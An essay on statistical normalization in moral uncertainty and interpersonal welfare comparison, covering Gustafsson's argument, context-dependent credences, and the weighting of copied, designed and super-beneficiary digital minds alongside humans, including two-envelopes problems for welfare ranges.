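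One could also object to the probability of 0.6 on the grounds that supposing T1 to be true shouldn't affect the chance of hearing an argument for it, which would remain 1/2. Gustafsson replies that this would also count against maximizing expected choiceworthiness when theories are comparable. Suppose going up is worth 5 on the theory that gains support and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 2 and 6 respectively, and the supported theory's credence rises to 3/4. Going up then has an expected value of 4 and going down 3, so going up seems right. But with a probability of 1/2, the plan of always going up would have a value of only 3 on each theory, and always going down would have 4.

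The person could also decide on a plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this would mean ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no reason why a decision made at one moment should bind later ones. Normalizing over all the plans available at the start would make equal range and Borda recommend going down. But the choice would then depend on options the person can no longer reach, which Gustafsson also finds implausible.

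A fixed exchange rate solves the problem. Suppose one unit on T2 is worth k units on T1. If the argument supports T1, going up gains 1 unit on T1 and loses 3 on T2, so it is better only if 0.6 is greater than 0.4 × 3k, which requires k to be below 1/2. If the argument supports T2, going up is better only if k is above 2. No single rate makes going up better in both cases. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value may still be the best approach even if the rate is arbitrary. He also considers the alternative that rationality requires being certain of one moral theory.

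This conclusion does not count against every form of statistical normalization. Broad equal variance with a fixed prior sets a fixed exchange rate between theories, so it cannot lead to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory. The same is true of broad equal range when every theory has a finite range. If the measure over options changed with experience, the exchange rate could change too, and the problem could return. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention conflicts between earlier and later choices as a reason for using a fixed prior, so their choice of measure has some motivation. Gustafsson's remaining objection to their method, that old priors shouldn't matter, is weaker than his argument against the narrow rules.

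Credences can also cause trouble if they vary between the options in a single choice. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose lowering credence in a theory for any option that one can't reliably evaluate on that theory. In their example, a firefighting robot must choose between a room containing scarce insulin and a room containing an unconscious patient. The two theories are act utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism, which mostly relies on rules and calculates consequences only in unusual cases.

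| | Credence for left | Value of left | Credence for right | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |

Left is better than right on both theories, but its expected choiceworthiness is only 2.2, compared with 2.61 for right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which says that an option that is better on every theory must be better overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can occur for a broad class of methods if the credences can vary freely with context. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and suggest that it may not be a defect.

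A simpler reason to distrust the result is that it depends on where a theory's zero point is set. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values doesn't change what the theory recommends, but left then scores 1.0 and right scores 0. Shifting a theory's zero point is harmless only if the theory has the same weight for every option. Here the weights vary, so the theories need a common zero as well as a common unit.

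### A version for people

Gustafsson's case relies on learning, but a similar problem can arise among people whose weights never change. The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Three people will face one of three equally likely menus. Each menu offers a choice between up and down:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up on menu 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Up on menu 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
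| Up on menu 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Down on any menu | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On every menu, two people prefer up and one prefers down. Narrow equal range assigns a total of 2 to up and 1 to down, so it always selects up. Narrow equal variance, narrow Borda and majority voting do the same. Each person's expected welfare is then (1 + 5 + 5)/3 = 11/3, or about 3.67, which is less than the 4 they would be guaranteed if down were always chosen. As in Gustafsson's argument, this result doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, because multiplying someone's numbers by ten doesn't change which plan is better for that person.

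Broad equal range normalizes over the whole span of values, from 1 to 5. A value of 4 is three quarters of the way up, so down scores 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, while up scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Broad equal range therefore selects down on every menu.

The same table works for three theories with a credence of 1/3 each. The plan of always going up is then worse in expectation on every theory, even though no new argument changes the agent's credences. My Favourite Theory avoids the problem if one theory has slightly more credence than the others, because the agent then follows that theory, which gets 5 on two menus and 4 on the third. Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory therefore requires changing credences, but a similar argument against the narrow rules does not.

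People have one remedy that theories lack, which is to make an agreement before they know which menu they will face. All three could agree always to choose down. If menu 1 then comes up, persons 2 and 3 will wish they could have 5 instead of 4, but they will have promised to choose down. Gustafsson asks why an earlier moment should have authority over a later one. Here the earlier moment has authority because that is when they made the agreement.

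But broad equal range doesn't guarantee an agreement that everyone would accept. Suppose person 1 might also suffer a disaster worth −95 in a different decision. Person 1's range is now 100, so the drop from 4 to 1 is only 3 per cent of it. Broad equal range then selects up on menu 1 and still selects down on menus 2 and 3. Person 1 expects 3, and the other two expect about 4.33. No alternative plan would be better for all three, but person 1 does worse than under the narrow rule, only because their life could go much worse than anyone else's.

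## Applying the rules to a population of humans and digital minds

In the last example, person 1 lost influence because their life could go much worse than anyone else's. Under broad equal range, a being whose life could go much better than anyone else's would also lose influence. Normalization may therefore appeal to people who worry that computer systems with enormous welfare could one day outweigh every human interest. In this section, a digital mind is a computer system that we assume has welfare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that current AI systems have interests that matter in their own right only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way.

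### What equal range caps

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The last column of the table shows what happens to each advantage when broad equal range is applied to whole lives.

| Path | Source of the advantage | Effect of broad equal range |
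|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Software makes exact copies quickly | No limit, since each copy adds a full range |
| Cost of living | The same resources support more minds | No limit on the number of minds |
| Subjective speed | Thousands of years of experience in one calendar year | Removes the advantage if the range covers a whole life |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasure, without boredom or tolerance | Caps the gain at one range, which may still be cheap to provide |
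| Hedonic range | Pleasures more intense than any human's | Removes part of the advantage |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wanting something very easy to provide | No limit on efficiency, since a tiny cost can buy a full range |
| Preference strength | Wanting things more strongly than humans do | Removes the advantage |
| Objective goods | Superhuman knowledge, friendship or achievement | Caps the gain at one range |
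| Mind scale | Minds much larger or smaller than a human's | Removes the advantage of large minds and favours small ones |

The last row shows a surprising side effect of equal range. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, building vast numbers of tiny minds produces the most welfare. Equal range meets that condition by definition, because it gives the largest and smallest minds the same range of 1.

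Shulman and Bostrom discuss normalization only in connection with preference strength. They accept that equal-say rules mostly rule out super-beneficiaries with unusually strong preferences, but they raise three objections. A digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind. The rules also ignore emotion and the other signs we usually use to judge how strongly someone wants something. And they give powerful agents with good alternatives the same weight as agents without such alternatives, so the powerful may have no reason to cooperate. Weights based on hypothetical bargaining would meet the third objection, but Shulman and Bostrom concede that this comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable.

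A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that the first path doesn't fit the definition. Digital minds could have more total welfare than humans simply because there are more of them, even if they use resources no more efficiently. This matters because normalization limits each individual's stakes but not the number of individuals, and equal variance doesn't limit the number either. If 10,000 copies of a digital mind each stand to lose 1 per cent of their range, they balance 100 humans who each stand to lose their whole range.

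The number of digital minds per human also affects a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom find attractive. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. Shulman and Bostrom think the third policy might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as the first, because digital minds could make the world so rich. Suppose both populations already exist, humans get 0.9 of their range under the compromise and nothing if the digital minds take everything, and each digital mind's position in its range is proportional to its resources. Compared with giving digital minds everything, the compromise gains 0.9 for each human and loses 0.0001 for each digital mind. Equal range therefore supports the compromise only if there are fewer than 9,000 digital minds per human. Above that number, it implies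 that humans should get nothing. The Forum post criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining the figure of 90 per cent, but a lower figure would only reduce the limit. At 50 per cent, it would be 5,000 digital minds per human.

### Copying a mind and splitting a theory

Suppose someone with 30 per cent credence in a moral theory realizes that it has ten versions and finds them equally plausible. Each version gets 3 per cent, so the total is still 30 per cent. Now suppose a population has 90 humans and 10 digital minds, and each digital mind becomes ten identical minds. The digital share of the population rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent, although nobody's preferences have changed.

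The difference arises because at most one version of a theory can be true, so we have to divide the same credence among the versions. But ten copies of a mind can all exist, and if each has experiences, all ten can be in pain at once.

The most practical reason to make copies of a mind share one weight is that otherwise anyone with enough hardware could buy control of a collective decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that giving each AI instance one vote would give the most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest imagining that humans could duplicate themselves at will. We would probably change the constitution so that nobody could win an election by creating the most voters, perhaps by making people share their voting power with their copies. Ten minds made from one would then have a tenth of a vote each,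 just as splitting a moral theory into versions divides its weight among them.

A second reason is that there may be no fact about how many copies exist. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes the Ignore-Copies view, on which making an exact copy of a happy or painful experience adds no happiness or pain, because the number of physical copies is not well defined. Counting is difficult even without exact copies. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that one widely used AI model might contain a separate subject for every active conversation, or only one for every persistent virtual instance. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that test, seventeen instances with a shared plan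 might be one agent, but this wouldn't show that they share a single experience of pain.

Bostrom (2006) asks whether two identical brains produce one experience or two. He leaves open the separate question of whether there would be one person or two. Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant*, an essay on how much weight to give different minds, describes one of his cases. Someone slides an insulator down the middle of every wire in a digital brain, leaving two thinner brains that run side by side, each doing what the original did. If this doesn't double the amount of experience, each half must contain half as much as the original. Bostrom thinks it creates a second mind, because the halves no longer depend on each other. If he is right, giving every mind equal weight would let someone double a mind's influence without adding any hardware.

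The case against sharing one weight among copies starts from the claim that a copy's experiences are as real as the original's. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) holds that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. Suppose a company is about to torture a digital mind, and first makes nine copies that it will treat well. If the ten share one weight, the torture counts for a tenth as much as it would have without the copies, though the victim suffers just as much. If the company tortures all ten, that counts for no more than torturing the original alone would have before the copies were made. Sharing can also penalize the wrong party, since the company made the copies and the digital mind may have had no choice.

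We could give copies separate weights as they diverge, but someone would have to decide how much difference is enough, and a manufacturer could add trivial differences to every copy. We also don't require identical twins, who start life with the same genes, to develop different personalities before each gets a vote.

The best arguments for and against making copies share a weight seem to concern different things, since the fear of bought elections is about votes and the torture case is about suffering. Bostrom and Shulman allow votes and welfare to be weighted differently. They think two beings can have the same moral status but different legal rights, and that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies. Someone who uses equal range as a fair voting procedure can therefore make copies share a weight, but someone who uses it to measure how much welfare is at stake can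 do so only if copies contain less experience, as the Ignore-Copies view implies.

Anyone measuring welfare still faces the problem of numbers. If every copy counts fully, the remaining option is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Society would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond or by issuing a limited number of permits. Similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory.

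### Minds designed to win

Someone who can choose a digital mind's preferences doesn't need many copies of it. Suppose a company wants a licence for a factory that would lower each neighbour's welfare by 2 per cent of its range. The company creates a digital mind that cares only that nobody refuses a licence of this kind. Such a refusal occurs in 1 per cent of the options anyone might face. Across those options, each neighbour's welfare is spread evenly from its lowest level to its highest.

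Under broad equal range, the designed mind has its full range at stake on this one issue, so it takes 50 neighbours to balance it. Equal variance makes this worse. The designed mind's standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1 of the distance from worst to best, so getting its way is worth about 10 standard deviations. For values spread evenly, the standard deviation is about 0.29 of the range, so a neighbour's whole range is worth only about 3.5. The other two measures of spread are more vulnerable still:

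| Rule | Worst to best, designed mind | Worst to best, neighbour | Neighbours who balance one designed mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Equal variance | 10.1 | 3.5 | 145 |
| Mean absolute difference | 50.5 | 3.0 | 842 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 100.0 | 4.0 | 1,250 |

Equal variance does limit the influence of a mind with an all-or-nothing preference about something common. If half of all options involved a refusal, getting its way would be worth only 2 standard deviations, and 29 neighbours could balance it. The designed mind has a larger swing between its best and worst options than a human whose values are spread evenly only if its preference is either violated or satisfied in less than about 9 per cent of options.

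A defender of equal variance could reply that the mind will usually have no influence because its issue seldom comes up. That reply is good if nobody knows which decisions are coming, but the company can create the mind the day before the hearing. The fixed prior still gives refusals a low probability, even though everyone now knows that a decision about one is imminent. Updating the prior would reduce the mind's influence, but could bring back the inconsistent choices that a fixed prior prevents.

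A different design of mind can exploit the Borda score. Suppose there are ten options, and each human ranks A first and B second. This puts A 2 points ahead of B for each human. A designer who wants B can create a mind that ranks B first and A last, which puts B 18 points ahead and offsets the rankings of nine humans. A human voter could do the same by lying about their ranking, but the designed mind is sincere, so a voting system that rewards honesty won't prevent this.

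Narrow normalization resists these designs better, at least when there are only two options. If the only choice is whether to grant the licence, each neighbour and each designed mind counts equally, and the company needs a majority. However, a neighbour who would lose their home counts for no more than a designed mind with a slight preference, and a company that can make one such mind can probably make more to help it reach a majority.

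Excluding odd preferences may be only a partial remedy. Some philosophers hold that satisfying an unreasonable desire, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, doesn't make a person better off. Others require that people endorse their desires or have the appropriate feelings. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet such conditions. A designer could give them ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy these in virtual reality using few resources. It would be harder, though, to use such desires to win a licence.

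Bostrom and Shulman instead propose that, when people create minds, they should prefer ones whose preferences, taken together, don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. This seems a better remedy than adjusting the normalization rule, because each rule rewards a different design of mind. Moral theories don't need this protection, because inventing a theory on which refusing a factory licence is the worst possible wrong gives nobody a reason to believe it.

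### Is every mind's best equally good?

The objections so far apply even if equal range measures each mind's stakes correctly. It may not do so if, as Shulman and Bostrom think, digital minds could feel pleasures more intense than any human's. They argue that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal has as much at stake per second. An engineer could make the two equally intense in a digital mind.

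The Forum post expresses doubt that the maximum intensity of pleasure can vary between conscious minds. It is hard to explain what makes one individual's pleasure more intense than another's, and according to the post, one of the best explanations implies that every mind's greatest pleasure is equally intense, and so is every mind's greatest pain. This would be a hedonist counterpart to Hausman's argument about preference satisfaction.

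A commenter replies that minds may differ in how their best and worst experiences compare. One person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times. If we give both people the same neutral point and the same greatest pleasure, their worst sufferings differ by a factor of two, so no scale can match all three points. The author concedes that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal. The commenter thinks we might still divide by the distance from worst to best if there is no true comparison to get wrong.

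This is also why equal range only partly limits super-beneficiaries with intense pleasures. If a human's worst suffering is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, moving from neutral to that pleasure covers 1/21 of their range, or about 5 per cent. If a digital mind's worst suffering and greatest pleasure are equally intense, the same move covers half. The digital mind's greatest pleasure therefore counts for about ten times as much as the human's, even though equal range gives their scales the same length. The human's worst suffering, however, counts for nearly twice as much as the digital mind's.

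Reducing Suffering gives an example that makes the relative view of intensity more appealing. Harry, a human, is exercising to music. His brain produces 500 signals of enjoyment and, at first, 500 signals of pain from his knee. When the pain falls to 50 signals, he decides that his knee doesn't really hurt. Sam, a snail, has 5 signals of enjoyment when a shock produces 50 signals of pain, and he recoils at once. Both have 50 pain signals, which make up about 9 per cent of Harry's signals and 91 per cent of Sam's. Carl Shulman replied that if all Harry's feelings became ten times weaker, he could still make most of the same choices, yet he would remember his earlier feelings as stronger and more important. The essay answers that if Sam's feelings became ten times weaker, he too would report that his earlier ones had been stronger, so such memories don't show how Harry's feelings compare with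 Sam's.

The relative view runs into problems with even simpler systems. Grilo objected that equal ranges would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best count as much as a human's. Reducing Suffering describes a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instructions a processor will need next. It has one goal, and a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it, but this is trivial compared with a zebra being eaten alive. Requiring a minimum complexity would exclude such systems and allow every remaining mind the same range, but a tiny difference at the threshold would then take a system from no weight to a human's weight. The essay favors weights that rise gradually with complexity. Anyone who adopts them no longer gives every mind an equal range, and needs a way to find out how large the ranges are.

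### Comparing welfare across substrates

Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, ask whether we could find this out for beings made of different materials, such as carbon-based animals and silicon-based computers. They reject as unwarranted a model in which every individual's welfare runs from −1 to 1, because some individuals may have larger welfare ranges than others. They instead place each individual's range within a common scale.

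Suppose an elephant's welfare range runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10 per cent as badly off as it could be, its welfare is −0.09. If the ant is 50 per cent as badly off as it could be, its welfare is −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off by a factor of 20. If both had the same range, the ant would be worse off by a factor of 5. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that assuming equal ranges can change which animal counts as worse off.

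We can't observe welfare ranges directly, so we need proxies, such as how much information a brain can process. Fischer and Sebo argue that such proxies make sense across species only if those species' experiences have broadly similar structures, functions and origins. All three could differ in a digital mind. The same amount of processing might then come with much more feeling in one kind of mind than in another, or with none.

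They nevertheless think that comparisons across substrates may be possible, for four reasons:

- Researchers once doubted that they could compare welfare between humans, and later between species, and in both cases they found methods that are good enough for some purposes.
- Many decisions don't require precision. To choose between saving an elephant and an ant from a fire, it may be enough to know that the elephant would probably suffer more.
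- Digital minds might be able to describe their experiences, which ants can't do.
- If welfare depends on preferences or on a list of goods, at least some of it may be easier to observe than feelings are.

The first reason seems weak, because the earlier successes relied on a shared biology that digital minds lack. The third is more promising, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that developers have an incentive to shape what AI systems say about themselves to avoid awkward questions about the systems' moral status. A developer seeking a claim to resources would have the opposite incentive. Fischer and Sebo are also sceptical of present AI testimony, but hope that some AI testimony will become credible as we understand these systems better.

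The second reason works best for digital minds that closely resemble humans. Fischer and Sebo imagine Fob, a virtual human with a severed artery, and Jeff, a biological human with a paper cut. If Fob has feelings at all, he is plausibly worse off than Jeff. For a system very different from humans, even a rough comparison may be impossible. Fischer and Sebo also want researchers to develop fair ways to make decisions without comparisons, and statistical normalization could be one of them.

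Assuming equal welfare ranges would be a risky default for the first digital minds, however. One respondent in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, expected many early systems to have subjective experience but a smaller welfare range than humans. If so, giving each system a human range would overstate its claims, and the total error would grow with each copy.

### Units and levels

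All these comparisons have been about gains and losses, but some policies also depend on who is worse off. A floor guarantees that nobody's welfare falls below a certain level, and a priority weight makes a benefit count for more if it goes to someone badly off. Both require comparable levels of welfare as well as comparable units.

Equal range stipulates welfare levels, which Hausman's argument would justify if welfare were preference satisfaction. Equal variance provides only a unit. We can set everyone's average option to 0, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* mentions doing this for convenience, but we would need a further assumption to conclude that everyone is equally well off at their average.

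A normalization can get the units right and the levels badly wrong. Suppose the true welfare of a human and a digital mind is as follows:

| | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital mind | 90 | 100 | 110 | 5 | 95 |

The human and the digital mind have the same range and variance, so either rule correctly treats a gain of 1 as equal for both. But the equal-range rule places the human at 0.75 and the digital mind at 0.25, and the equal-variance rule places the human one standard deviation above its own average and the digital mind one below. A priority weight based on either number would favour the digital mind, even though it is 90 units better off.

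The choice of levels matters for a basic income. Shulman and Bostrom worry that an equal payment to humans and a fast-growing digital population would fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying for equal benefits instead could mean giving a digital mind a year of life and not giving a human a day. The Forum post argues in response that fairness doesn't require equal payments, since disabled people receive benefits that others don't. A welfare floor would justify larger payments to humans if they need more to reach it, but we could set one only if we knew which human and digital lives were at the same level. The total cost would also rise with every copy that needed support.

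We also need a zero point when deciding whether to create minds, because we have to know which lives are worth living. On a scale from 0 to 1, every new mind adds something to the total unless its life is the worst possible. If a life becomes worth living at 0.4, creating a mind at 0.1 should lower the total by 0.3, but on the zero-one scale it raises the total by 0.1. The threshold also can't be the same for every mind. If the neutral point for feelings marks where life becomes worth living, it is at 0.5 for a mind whose best and worst feelings are equally intense, and at about 0.95 for a human whose worst suffering is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure.

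Choosing under moral uncertainty requires only common units if the credences are the same for every option. The theories also stay the same whichever option one chooses, whereas a decision about digital minds can change how many individuals there are.

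## When individuals and theories must be compared at once

How much welfare a digital mind could have depends partly on what welfare is. Fischer and Sebo name several candidates: pleasant and unpleasant experiences, satisfied desires, the flourishing of a living thing, and a list of objective goods. They suggest estimating how likely each theory is and how much welfare the mind could have if that theory were true, then combining the estimates. This last step raises both comparison problems, because each theory implies its own exchange rate between human welfare and the mind's, and averaging those rates requires a common scale for the theories.

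The theories can disagree sharply. According to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), sentience would probably be enough for an AI system to have welfare, but current systems are fairly unlikely to be sentient. The paper considers a minimal kind of agency fairly likely in current systems but probably not enough for welfare. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that this uncertainty may be permanent, so waiting for better evidence may not help.

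### One mind and two envelopes

Suppose someone can raise either a human or a digital mind from the bottom of its welfare range to the top. They have equal credence in two theories. On the first, the digital mind's welfare range is twice the human's, and on the second, it is a thousandth of the human's.

If the human's range is 1 on both theories, the mind's expected range is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 1.0005. The mind counts for about one human, and helping it is very slightly better. But if we keep the same theories and credences and instead set the mind's range at 1 on both theories, the human's range is 0.5 on the first and 1,000 on the second. That averages 500.25, so the mind counts for about 0.002 of a human.

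Brian Tomasik describes this problem in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, using a choice between helping a human and helping two elephants. The name comes from an older puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and someone picks one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much, so switching seems to raise the expected amount by 25 per cent. After switching, the same argument favours switching back.

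Ackermans (2025) finds that some versions of this argument fail because they ignore uncertainty about the unit of measurement. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, "the amount in my envelope" means $20 when the other envelope holds half as much and $10 when it holds twice as much. Measured in dollars, switching is equally likely to gain or lose $10.

It is less clear what could take the place of dollars for theories of welfare. Tomasik thinks the answer depends on the kind of uncertainty. Someone might be sure that what matters is the firing rate of neurons in certain pleasure centres, and unsure only how much of this firing happens in an elephant. One scale then covers every possibility, and the expected value is well defined. But if the person is unsure whether to value brains by their size, there are two value functions with no common unit. Tomasik considers this the same problem as comparing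 utility between people, and prefers to use an imaginary parliament in which delegates bargain on behalf of the theories.

In the example, everything depends on one number. Let k be the human's welfare range on the second theory divided by the human's range on the first, with both measured in a common unit. The mind then counts for

(2 + 0.001k) / (1 + k)

humans. Fixing the human's value makes k equal to 1, and fixing the mind's value makes it 2,000. Other values of k can produce any answer between 0.001 and 2.

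### Normalizing theories or individuals

Statistical rules offer a way to choose k. Take three options, where doing nothing leaves both individuals at the bottom of their ranges:

| | Help the human | Help the mind | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second theory | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |

Giving the theories equal range divides the first row by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Helping the human then scores 0.75 on average and helping the mind scores about 0.50, so the mind counts for about 0.67 times as much as the human.

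One could instead apply equal range to the two individuals within each theory. This shrinks the mind's range from 2 to 1 on the first theory and stretches it from 0.001 to 1 on the second. On both theories, helping the mind is then exactly as good as helping the human, so the disagreement disappears.

| Method | k | Humans the mind counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the human's value | 1 | 1.0005 |
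| Equal variance across theories | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Equal range across theories | 2 | 0.67 |
| Fix the mind's value | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| Equal range across individuals within each theory | Any | 1 |

The theories disagree only about the size of the mind's range, and normalizing individuals removes that information before the credences can have any effect. Normalizing theories keeps the information but changes how much each theory counts. Someone who wants individuals to have an equal say may accept ignoring the size of their ranges, but someone trying to estimate welfare should not, because the mind's weight would stay at 1 even given strong evidence that it feels almost nothing. The sudden jump at the threshold of having welfare also returns, because the mind counts for half a human if it has no welfare on the second theory and for a whole one if it has any.

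Someone could also normalize both individuals and theories. In this example the order makes no difference, because normalizing individuals gives a ratio of 1 whether it comes first or last. The order matters once the theories disagree about what is good for the mind. Suppose that on the first theory only pleasure benefits the mind, by 2, and on the second only achieving its goal benefits it, by 0.001. The options are now to help the human, give the mind pleasure, achieve the mind's goal, or do nothing.

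| Order | Help the human | Give the mind pleasure | Achieve the mind's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals first, then theories | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Theories first, then individuals | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

Normalizing individuals first gives the mind a full range on each theory, so its pleasure and its goal get equal weight. If theories are normalized first, the benefit of pleasure is still 1,000 times that of the goal when the two accounts of the mind's welfare are averaged, and stretching the average to a full range afterwards preserves that ratio. What counts as good for the mind therefore depends on the credences under the first order, but mostly on the theory that gives the mind more at stake under the second.

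Giving the theories equal range has another odd effect when there are many minds. Suppose the second option helps 1,000 such minds. The range is then 2,000 on the first theory and 1 on the second, so k is 2,000. Each mind counts for only about 0.002 of a human, as it does when we fix the mind's value, so the whole group counts for about two humans. If we fixed the human's value instead, the group would count for about 1,000 humans.

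The same rule can also limit the weight of a super-beneficiary, even without normalizing individuals. Suppose the first theory gives a single mind a range 2 million times a human's, but we have only 1 per cent credence in that theory. The mind counts for about 20,000 humans if we hold the human's value fixed, but for about 0.01 of a human under equal range across theories with the original three options.

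### Fixing the unit by human experience

Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for fixing the human's value. Holden Karnofsky had compared the two calculations for humans and chickens in 2018 and found fixing the human's value more intuitive, but saw no clear principle for preferring it.

St. Jules proposes that people value their own experiences directly, without needing to know what produces them. Learning that the human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would not make a headache matter less, and neither would learning which theory of consciousness is true. Such theories are rival explanations of the same experiences, so those experiences can provide the common unit.

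He compares this to discovering that ice is water. Someone who values water would conclude that the world contains more of what they value, not that the water in their glass is worth less. Similarly, if a digital mind turned out to have the same kind of suffering as humans, there would be more suffering in the world than people thought, but human suffering would matter as much as before. On this view, much of the uncertainty about other minds is factual, which is the kind for which expected values make sense under Tomasik's distinction.

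Fixing the value of a chicken or a machine would lack this justification, because people understand its experiences only by comparison with their own. It can also fail mathematically, because if there is any chance that the mind has no welfare, the human's value measured in units of the mind's is infinite or undefined. St. Jules mentions that averaging over the facts within each moral theory before calculating the ratio partly solves this problem. If a mind has a 10 per cent chance of a range of 2 and otherwise has no welfare, its expected range is 0.2, and a human with a range of 1 counts for five such minds. But averaging doesn't help if some moral theory gives the mind no value regardless of the facts.

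*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* uses a similar argument to defend the research group Rethink Priorities' estimates of animals' welfare ranges. A pricked finger hurts the same amount regardless of how brain size relates to suffering. The estimates mostly assume hedonism, and treat brain size and behaviour as evidence of how much an animal feels, not as things that matter in themselves. The post advises against straightforwardly extending the method to non-biological systems, where such evidence is less reliable. Measuring welfare in human units therefore doesn't determine whether 2 or 0.001 is a reasonable estimate for a machine.

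The argument also assumes there is a fact about how much the machine feels. Some people think that once we know everything about how a system works, the only remaining question is whether to classify its states as suffering. If they are right, the uncertainty is about values after all, and the two-envelopes problem returns.

### Where the human unit is less secure

St. Jules accepts that human welfare may not provide a single unit. Someone might think a certain human preference is equally likely to matter half or twice as much as a certain human pain. The preference is then worth 1.25 times as much as the pain on average if the pain's value is fixed, but the pain is worth 1.25 times as much as the preference on average if the preference's value is fixed. He suggests doing the calculation separately for each human reference point, then using a method that needs no common unit, such as a moral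 parliament. If the ratios between reference points are known at least roughly, one can take a weighted sum instead.

Suppose the figure of 2 comes from a preference theory and the figure of 0.001 from hedonism. Setting k to 1 then assumes that a human has the same amount at stake on both theories. If k could be anything from 0.5 to 2, the mind counts for between 0.67 and 1.33 humans. This range doesn't settle the choice between the two individuals, but it rules out the figure of 0.002. A human unit can therefore be useful even when it is imprecise, because the two theories may differ much less about humans than about machines.

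Some theories may have too little in common for even a rough comparison. Realists about phenomenal consciousness believe that experiences have private, indescribable qualities, while illusionists think that introspection misleads us into believing in such qualities. If a realist thinks pain matters because of those qualities and an illusionist thinks it matters for some other reason, they don't ground its value in the same thing. St. Jules thinks moral theories should value consciousness "whatever it is", which would give both sides a shared reference point, but he is much less convinced by the comparison in this case. This limitation is important for digital minds because a realist and an illusionist could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has anything that matters.

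The same difficulty can arise between total utilitarianism and views on which only the interests of existing people give us reasons. A total utilitarian may value welfare itself, while someone who holds the other view may care about welfare only because particular people want their lives to go well. They would then have different reasons for helping the same person, so the value of that help may not provide a common unit for comparing the theories.

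### Whose experience?

A commenter on *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* imagines an alien complaining that anyone who uses human welfare as the unit is a "human-centric chauvinist". The charge is partly misplaced, because fixing the human's value tends to give other beings more weight. In the digital-mind example, a human measuring in human welfare would count the mind as 1.0005 humans. If the mind were equally unsure about the ratio and used its own welfare as the unit, it would count the human as about 500 minds, so each would choose to help the other. The more serious objection is that the right choice shouldn't depend on who does the calculation.

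St. Jules replies that the human and the alien have different evidence, because each knows only its own experience. They may also have slightly different concepts of suffering. If so, their disagreement is no stranger than a disagreement between a utilitarian who values pleasure and one who values satisfied desires.

Another commenter on the post tests this reply with a case in which moral weight depends only on the number of neurons. A human and an alien can each save either a human or an alien crew member. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other species has as many neurons as its own, a 25 per cent chance that it has a tenth as many, and a 25 per cent chance that it has ten times as many. For each of them, the other species' expected count is 3.025 times that of their own, so the human wants to save the alien and the alien wants to save the human. Their positions are exactly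 alike, so something is wrong with the reasoning. If both counts come from the same probability distribution with a finite average, their expected values are equal, even though the expected ratio is above 1.

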